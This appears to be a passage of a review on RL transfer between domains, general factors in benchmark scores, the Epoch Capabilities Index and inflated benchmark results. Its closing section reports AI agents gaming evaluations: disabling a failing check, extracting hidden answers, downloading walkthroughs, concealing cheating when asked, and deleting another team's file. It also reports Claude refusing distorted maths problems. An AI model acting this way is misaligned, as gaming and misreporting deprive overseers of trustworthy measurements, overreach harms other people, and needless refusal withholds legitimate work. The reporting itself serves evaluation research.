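Training on one set of problems makes the strategies that worked there more likely on similar-looking problems. In the theory's limiting case, the model drops every other strategy and keeps the favoured ones in their original proportions.

For example, suppose the base model would approach a new kind of problem with algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% of the time and a standard formula 20% of the time. If training favours algebra and the formula so strongly that search disappears, their shares rise to 71% and 29%. If only algebra works on the new problem, the chance of picking a valid strategy rises from 50% to 71%. If only search works, it falls from 30% to zero. Transfer therefore helps only if the strategies that training favoured are valid for the new task, and some overlap may not be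 enough. If search and the formula both work, the chance falls from 50% to 29%, even though training favoured the formula.

This is a plausible account of how training on the same mathematics problems could help one model and harm another, since the two start out using different strategies most often. It also explains how coverage can rise without any new strategy, when training makes a rare but valid one more common. But the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that training never adds to the list. Predicting with it would also be hard, because that requires knowing in advance which strategies a new task needs and which ones training made more common.

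### New abilities or likelier ones

The practical effect of this training depends on how much it raises a model's chance of success. Strictly speaking, it never makes an impossible answer possible, because a language model already assigns some probability to every sequence of tokens and training only changes those probabilities. But that would also be true if a model that had never learned any physics came to derive general relativity. Raising a success rate from 5% to 50% makes a model more reliable, while raising it from one in a trillion to 50% gives users an ability they could not in practice have obtained by repeated sampling.

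The fall in Pass@N that Yue and colleagues found doesn't rule out changes of the second kind, because it is a net figure. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but that more stopped being solvable. They attribute the losses to overtraining. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it in 256, so further training on it can't raise Pass@256 but does make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, Pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base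 model's on difficult benchmarks.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reproduced both effects in a small image-classification network. They first trained it on data with some classes much rarer than others, then used reinforcement learning. Practice on the rare classes raised Pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. This may explain why results on language models differ so much between tests. A model that is poor at a task, as on BoxNet, has little to forget, so its gains are visible. In fields where the model has already had a lot of practice, such as mathematics, losses on easier problems can hide gains on harder ones.

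Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose association with reasoning was close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which output the model finally chose, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The two papers examined different things, so both could be right. A feature's association with reasoning might also rise without any new ability, because the model has started writing the kind of text that activates the feature.

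### From mathematics to code, logic and games

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest gains. Training Qwen3-4B on 5,000 mathematics problems, with almost no programming among them, raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 58.5% to 82.9%. This gain didn't depend on anything specific to mathematics, because another copy of the model reached 82.3% after training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model rating its responses and no correct answers to compare them with. That copy also scored 79.2% on MATH500, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 training prompts. The most likely explanation is that the base model could already program much better than its score suggested, and that many kinds of reinforcement learning would have brought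 out this ability.

Performance in open-ended conversation, which a program can't check, depended much more on the kind of training. On AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the responses, the base model had a win rate of 4%, compared with 30% for the copy trained on mathematics and 61% for the copy trained on chat. The mathematics copy did not improve on GPQA Diamond.

In February 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *When Domains Interact* that transfer was much less even with the same base model. They trained separate copies of the model on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems for each. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows each copy's score at the end of training.

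| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

All four copies began at about 40% in mathematics, and even practice with knights-and-knaves problems added 24 points. Mathematics training, however, raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%. Large gains in logic or puzzles required training on that subject. Yang and colleagues suggest that pre-training had covered a lot of mathematics but few such puzzles, so training in any subject could bring out mathematical skill but not a skill the model barely had.

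Some of the mathematics gain probably comes from format again. Yin and colleagues measured the same base model at 71.6% on the same mathematics test, higher than any trained copy in the table. On the science test, which has four options per question, the copies started at around 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the mathematics copy was still below 25% after training.

The logic result is harder to dismiss, and it is evidence against the idea that training on mathematics improved coding by strengthening a general reasoning ability. Working out who is lying requires the same kind of step-by-step deduction as a mathematical proof. If training on mathematics had improved deduction in general, the logic score should have risen much more.

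*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found similarly lopsided transfer among four subjects. Training on one subject improved results in another in nine of the 12 possible pairings. Training on mathematics helped in every other subject, but training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the mathematics result by 4 points. Transfer can also fail within a subject. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO's gains on one programming benchmark didn't carry over to others, whereas methods that trained mainly on failed answers did produce transfer.

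Games are a useful test of whether training carries over, because they look so unlike written problems. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games drawn in text characters and tested it on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry, graphs and games. The base model scored 56.0%, compared with 59.0% for a copy trained on code, 62.3% for one trained on mathematics and 63.5% for the one trained on games. The games copy's lead over the mathematics copy is small but unlikely to be luck (95% range 0.4 to 2.0 points). However, the mathematics copy had only 100 problems to learn from, and some of the test problems were games. On separate tests of competition mathematics and software engineering, the changes were inconclusive.

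### What small models can show about frontier systems

In experiments on small open models, researchers can treat two copies of a model identically except for the training problems, and so establish what caused a change. These experiments are enough to show that training on checkable problems sometimes helps with other tasks, but not always. They are much less useful for estimating how much transfer to expect in the strongest commercial models.

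Model size and training length are part of the reason. Most of these models have between 4 and 14 billion weights, and they train for hours or days on a few thousand problems. Cheng and colleagues tried to predict the effect of longer training by extending their Qwen runs from 200 steps to 350. Their forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning, where transfer matters most.

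Frontier developers also train on many subjects at once, while *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open research trains on one. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science, then mathematics, then logic, it scored 64% on logic. When they mixed the three subjects, it scored 95%, compared with 88% for training on logic alone. Cheng and colleagues' theory suggests that a wider mixture should also favour a wider range of strategies, so a new task is more likely to need one of them. If so, small single-subject experiments may underestimate transfer in frontier systems.

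Training on a wide mixture of subjects also makes transfer harder to detect. If a commercial model becomes better at legal analysis, the improvement may have come from training on mathematics or on legal problems, and outsiders usually can't find out which. A developer could find out by leaving one subject out of the mixture and testing the finished model on it. Without such an experiment, it is hard to know whether a model's hacking skill came from general training in programming or from practice at hacking.

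## Whether different benchmarks measure one shared ability

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with one subject left out, but they can compare the scores of many finished models. If the models best at mathematics are also best at programming and at questions about biology, a single ability may explain all three. Psychologists have made this argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain this. Researchers now apply his method, factor analysis, to AI, treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

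### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis treats each score as a mixture of hidden abilities and noise. With one hidden ability, or factor, the equation is

score of model m on benchmark b = (loading of b × ability of m) + noise.

The loading measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. If there are several hidden abilities, the equation includes each one with its own loading. Analysts usually first rescale each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and they put the ability on the same scale.

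Nobody can observe a shared ability directly, so analysts infer each benchmark's loading, meaning its correlation with that ability, from the correlations between benchmarks. If the noise on one benchmark is unrelated to the noise on another, the correlation between the two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Suppose that tests of mathematics, programming and science have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Mathematics and programming then correlate at 0.72, mathematics and science at 0.63, and programming and science at 0.56. An analyst can recover the mathematics loading from these correlations alone, since 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.9.

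A single factor will fit almost any three tests that correlate positively, but it can fail to fit four. If two mathematics tests correlate at 0.9, two programming tests correlate at 0.9, and each mathematics test correlates with each programming test at only 0.3, no set of four loadings reproduces all six correlations, so the analyst needs a second factor.

Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains. In the three-test example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, so the factor explains about 65% on average. If a general factor explains 75% of the variance, about three-quarters of the variation in scores between the sampled models follows one common ranking. This doesn't mean that a single ability accounts for three-quarters of how a model answers a question. The percentage could also be quite different for other models or tests.

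Some researchers report the share of total variance explained by one factor, while others report the share of common variance, which excludes variance specific to each benchmark. Many use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance. This method does not account for noise separately, and its first component would capture at least 20% of the variance even if five benchmarks were unrelated.

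### One factor, three or eight

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one general factor. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac had also reported a general factor, in open models. Ilić and Gignac first tried to group their tests by abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fitted well enough, so they settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They preferred to call the general factor achievement rather than intelligence because they saw little evidence of fluid ability.

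Other studies kept more factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The table compares the results of Ilić and Gignac and of Burnell and colleagues with those of three other papers: *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026).

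| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2, one of them general | 66% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of common variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 74.5% of common variance |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The number of factors a study finds depends heavily on its rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues used a lenient rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than one average test. Zhu's stricter rule keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. Zhu's second factor failed both rules. When only one factor is kept, it accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu's 74.5% comes from a separate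 analysis that extracted three factors.

Separate factors can also correlate with each other. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so an analyst could place a general factor above all three, as psychologists often do for human abilities. The study's sample was too small for the three-factor model to meet the usual standards of fit.

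The largest samples are less informative than their size suggests, because many of the models are closely related. Kearns's 4,395 models share 64 basic designs, and Ilić and Gignac cut their initial 3,862 models to 591, mainly to remove near-duplicates.

### The release-date objection

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can create a general factor. Suppose that one team of engineers improves a model's translation every year while another improves its programming, and that the two teams' work has nothing in common. Across models from many years,

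translation score = time trend + independent noise,

programming score = time trend + independent noise.

If the trend has a variance of 9 and each noise term has a variance of 1, each benchmark's scores have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Any two benchmarks share only the trend, so their scores have a covariance of 9 and a correlation of 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. The first principal component of five such benchmarks would account for 92% of the variance, slightly more than the 90% that Krakauer found for real models. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero because the trend would be the same for all of them.

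Epoch AI makes the same point about its own data, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. The usual remedy is to estimate how much each score rises with release date, subtract that amount, and analyse what is left. When Krakauer did this, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, but the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

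Zhu used more varied benchmarks and newer models, taken from a leaderboard captured in July 2026. Adjusting for date lowered the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, and the strict rule still kept one factor. The change is very uncertain, with a 95% range from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each model once, rather than once per reasoning setting, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and fell by 24 points.

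Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation among 19 reasoning and language tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He suspected that the dominant factor in studies like these mostly reflected size. When he included size in the analysis and transformed the scores to allow for guessing and the 100% ceiling, three smaller factors replaced his 72% factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But the transformation alone produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The apparent dominance of one factor was therefore due more to the shape of the scoring scale than to model size.

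A shared factor remains in all three studies, but subtracting the date doesn't isolate a general ability. It may remove too much, because a general ability would itself have risen with time. It may also remove too little, because release date is only a rough guide to how much effort and money went into a model. In the example above, suppose the correlation is really caused by investment in both skills, and release date captures only half the variance in that investment. The remaining variance of 4.5 would still make the adjusted scores correlate at 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.82, although the two skills have nothing to do with each other.

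Zhu also ran a more practical test by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance. Release timing and scale explained only 46%, so the average contains much information that a model's date and size do not. Three factors explained 81%, but they did worse than the average under some prediction methods. A model's average score is therefore a good guide to how it will rank on another public benchmark, whatever the reason.

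### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in early 2024 and has since broken up as models specialised. He grouped models by period and ran a principal component analysis on each group's scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the next six months, and 64% for four models released after that, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering.

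The last figure provides almost no evidence of specialisation. With only four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated, because so few data points leave little room for several independent patterns. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor.

The fall from 92% to 80% might also be a statistical artefact. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together, and noise makes up more of the remaining variation. If the shared variance in the earlier example shrinks from 9 to 1 and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.5 even though the models are no more specialised than before.

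His other evidence is that the residuals, the scores left after he subtracts the general factor, correlate at −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had masked, but the subtraction itself nearly guarantees this number. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five residuals must then sum to about zero, and if the residuals vary equally across benchmarks, their average correlation is about −0.25.

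Scores on competition mathematics still correlated positively with scores on doctoral-level science (0.59), as did scores on school-level word problems with scores on short programming tasks (0.53). These pairings may reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, or only a difference between hard tests and easy ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one ranking captures most of the differences between models, it is convenient to put it on a scale. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares to an IQ test. The index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks through the formula

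expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%.

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were run on. It sets the arbitrary scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, but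 the index belongs to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* uses the same formula to score models by subject. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from mathematics or software benchmarks alone. An index for hacking tests uses a slightly different procedure. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

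Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a case in which the ranking of two models depends on the subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics, but only 164 in software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1.

These gaps are small compared with progress over time. Epoch AI estimates that the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software equals two to three months of progress, and the six points between GPT-6 Astra's two subject scores equal about five months. But mathematics and programming are two of the fields in which developers train models most heavily, so the gaps could be much larger in fields with less training. The subject scores also cannot show whether AI has improved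 faster in mathematics than in software, because the method scales both to rise at the same overall rate as the general index.

The index assumes a single dimension and would produce one number per model even if the data had several dimensions, so that number does not show that one dimension fits the data well. Epoch AI found that correlations between the index and the benchmarks in it ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some correlation is inevitable because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. Developers can also raise a model's score on the index by training for the benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that even the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

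### What a test that nobody has trained for would show

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and anything that raises it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want models that can do everything. Krakauer raises the intermediate possibility that models improve together because they learn from overlapping collections of internet text and use the same basic design.

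Researchers can tell the explanations apart with a test that no developer has optimized for. An example would be a benchmark that asks models to find mistakes in knitting patterns.

- If there is one common ability, a model's general index should predict its score from the start, even for models released before the benchmark existed.
- If common training inputs are responsible, the score should depend on how much the shared text contains about knitting. The index would predict much less about a craft that people rarely describe in writing, and a model trained on unusual text would break the pattern.
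- If developers are improving every test at once, the index should predict little among models of the same age. Scores should stay low until a company starts training for the test, and then rise mainly for that company's models.

More than one of these may be true, and the evidence so far is thin. Epoch AI's analysis found a first component that explained about half the variance and a much weaker second one. Models scored higher on the second component the more they resembled Anthropic's Claude, which was strong at operating software and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. But the second component was only borderline statistically significant.

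By May 2026 the pattern had partly faded. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still did better in software than their general scores implied, but that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Anthropic may have put more effort into mathematics, or rising general ability may have closed the gap. The scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

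Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tasks that psychologists use to study the human mind to test AI models. In one, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. In another, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that cannot contain one. Scores on the tasks correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, but the tasks also measured something that those benchmarks did not.

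On the text versions, the best of the ten models matched or beat people. With pictures alone, several models scored near zero on the harder search task. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures, but 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. One general ability to keep track of things would not by itself predict this difference, although models could have such an ability and still score badly on pictures because their vision is poor. These tasks are well known in psychology, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them. Ten models are also too few to measure a correlation precisely.

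A cleaner experiment is hard to run, partly because outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on. Epoch AI also suspects that new benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make unusual tests look less related to the general factor than they are.

### Why correlation doesn't reveal a mechanism

Even a general factor that fit benchmark scores perfectly would describe only how models differ from one another, not what happens inside any of them. Cars with good brakes tend to have good stereos because expensive cars have both, but no single part does both jobs.

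The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a version of this argument against Spearman in 1916. Suppose models have 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 600 of them. Any two tests will share about 360 skills, and if a score is the sum of the skills a test uses, the two scores will correlate at about 360 ÷ 600 = 0.6. A large set of such tests would produce a clean general factor, or g, even though the models have no general ability. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, and factor analysis alone can establish only the summary.

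A weak general factor would not prove that models lack a general reasoning mechanism. If every model had the same mechanism and it worked equally well in all of them, it would create no differences between models and therefore no general factor.

Experiments that change one model are better evidence about causes. If a single ability determined scores in both mathematics and logic, training that greatly improved one should have improved the other. Mathematics practice helped Yang and colleagues' model only a little with logic puzzles. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it helped one model on some tests and harmed the other model. Those models were small, but the results are hard to reconcile with a single ability determining every score. Researchers could also look for a component inside a model that is active across many subjects, disable it, and see whether performance falls in all of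 them.

The reason scores rise together matters most if developers change what they train for. Suppose a company leaves advanced biology out of its training as a precaution. If one common ability lies behind the scores, the model's skill in biology may keep rising with everything else. If the scores rise together because developers work on each skill separately, its skill in biology should stall while the general index keeps climbing, and the index would overstate the danger.

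## How a score can rise without the ability behind it

An index such as Epoch AI's is only as reliable as the scores that go into it. Apart from the effects of scoring rules and harnesses, a score can overstate an ability for four reasons, each of which needs a different check: the model saw the questions during training, it relies on shortcuts that work only on familiar questions, its developer trained it for that test, or it cheats.

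### Contamination and new questions

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. One problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, but the problems had been online for three years, so the models might simply have learned the answers.

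Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without AI. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because a lower score might otherwise only mean that the new problems were harder. When they showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

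Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. The strongest models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

That doesn't mean the strongest models had never seen the questions. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old test and can solve a share p of questions it hasn't seen. Then

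old score = m + (1 − m) × p,

new score = p,

and the gap between them is m × (1 − p). If m is 20%, a model that can solve 60% of unseen questions scores 68% on the old test, a gap of 8 points. A model that can solve 95% scores 96%, a gap of one point. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that the training data were clean, but good evidence that the old score was about right. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

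Even the contaminated models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

In September 2026 OpenAI ran a similar check on hacking. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 100% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models had read about the older flaws in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws from the previous three months, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%.

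Contamination shouldn't be blamed for the whole fall from 100% to 39%, because the new set is probably harder. If the two sets were equally hard, the formula would imply that Astra had memorised every flaw in the old one. OpenAI describes no attempt to match their difficulty, and it warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires.

The comparison between the two models is more informative, because both faced the same flaws. If Astra's lead had come from remembering old flaws, it should have shrunk on new ones. Instead Astra scored seven times as much as Sol, and still over three times as much when Sol hit the limit on turns less often and scored 11.5%. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about, so it can't have read about them. But with only 20 flaws in the test, a different selection could easily have moved Astra's score by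 ten points.

### Shortcuts and changed questions

A model may get a question right by matching it to a similar one and repeating the steps. Researchers can test for this by changing the numbers or the wording and seeing whether the model still succeeds.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst, although both sets required the same reasoning.

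Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Details like this cut accuracy by up to 65%, and first showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem often made little difference. The researchers suggested that language models can't reason logically and only imitate the steps they saw in training.

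The results with changed names and numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right could easily have got 76 or 84 on another hundred of the same difficulty. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers on average, and correcting for this made the change insignificant in four of the eight models. A model that struggles to multiply large numbers has a weakness, but it may still understand how to solve the problem. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

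This doesn't show that the other models are free of the problem. A hundred original questions are also too few to rule out a small drop, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant details.

All the models in that study were small and none was recent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems in August 2026. The stronger models largely handled new wording and formats, and only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added irrelevant context. But GSM-Symbolic has itself been public since 2024, and *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) warns that good results on it may now reflect familiarity with the dataset.

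*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. It distorted the text in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards, mixing two problems together, or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. If a distortion needed decoding, the prompt explained how.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
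| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's score dropped because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. So a test meant to expose an inflated score can also make a capable model look weak.

The score drops for the open models, Qwen3 and Nemotron, are also hard to interpret, because a model has to decode the text before it can do the mathematics. Qwen3 did fairly well when the researchers swapped words for other words, but scored zero on some distortions that separated the letters. Even Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the text.

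The distortions also can't rule out contamination, because they leave the answers unchanged and a model that decodes a memorised problem can still recall its answer. GPT-5.4's small drop shows that it didn't depend on the usual layout, but doesn't show that it worked out the answers.

Frontier models still fail on some altered questions. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples from July 2026 of changes to olympiad problems that lowered frontier models' accuracy without changing the correct answer. Experts made some of these changes by exploiting mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. The examples show that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

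### Training for the test

A developer can raise a model's score without leaking any test questions, by training it on thousands of similar problems. New questions of the same kind may not expose this, because the practice helps with them too. A test that measures the same ability in a different way is more likely to expose it.

OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra include several programming tests. DeepSWE covers software engineering, and Terminal-Bench covers work through a computer's command line.

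| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scores about the same as Astra on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, but gets only a third of Astra's score on Terminal-Bench. Heavy training on tasks like DeepSWE's would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness at the command line. On a third test, the main set of FrontierCode, Gemini scored 43.6% and Astra 53.3%. DeepSWE therefore probably overstates how close Gemini is to Astra, though we can't tell why from these scores.

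In psychology, a test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks. Discriminant validity is hard to establish for AI because scores on tests of different abilities correlate strongly.

Kearns argues that combining many tests should give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. Combining tests reduces the effect of errors that differ from test to test, such as wrong answer keys, but it doesn't correct for developers training for all the popular tests.

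### Cheating and how to catch it

An agent with tools can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found several ways of doing this:

- In a hacking competition, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and submitted the answer it contained.
- GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but flooded it with random data instead.
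- When a check in a program was failing because of a bug, o4-mini disabled the check and left the bug alone.

At that time, successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. For instance, on only five of 498 software tasks, o4-mini passed the tests with code that clearly would not have fixed the problem. New questions offer little protection against the first kind of cheating, because an agent with internet access can find a solution that someone posted after its training ended.

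By mid-2026 cheating had made one important measurement nearly useless. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
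|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, and counting it as a success assumes the model could have done so. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

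*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

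Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because their answers and written reasoning often didn't disclose it. AISI's staff therefore read the records of each run themselves before publishing a capability result. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured how often the agent cheated. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

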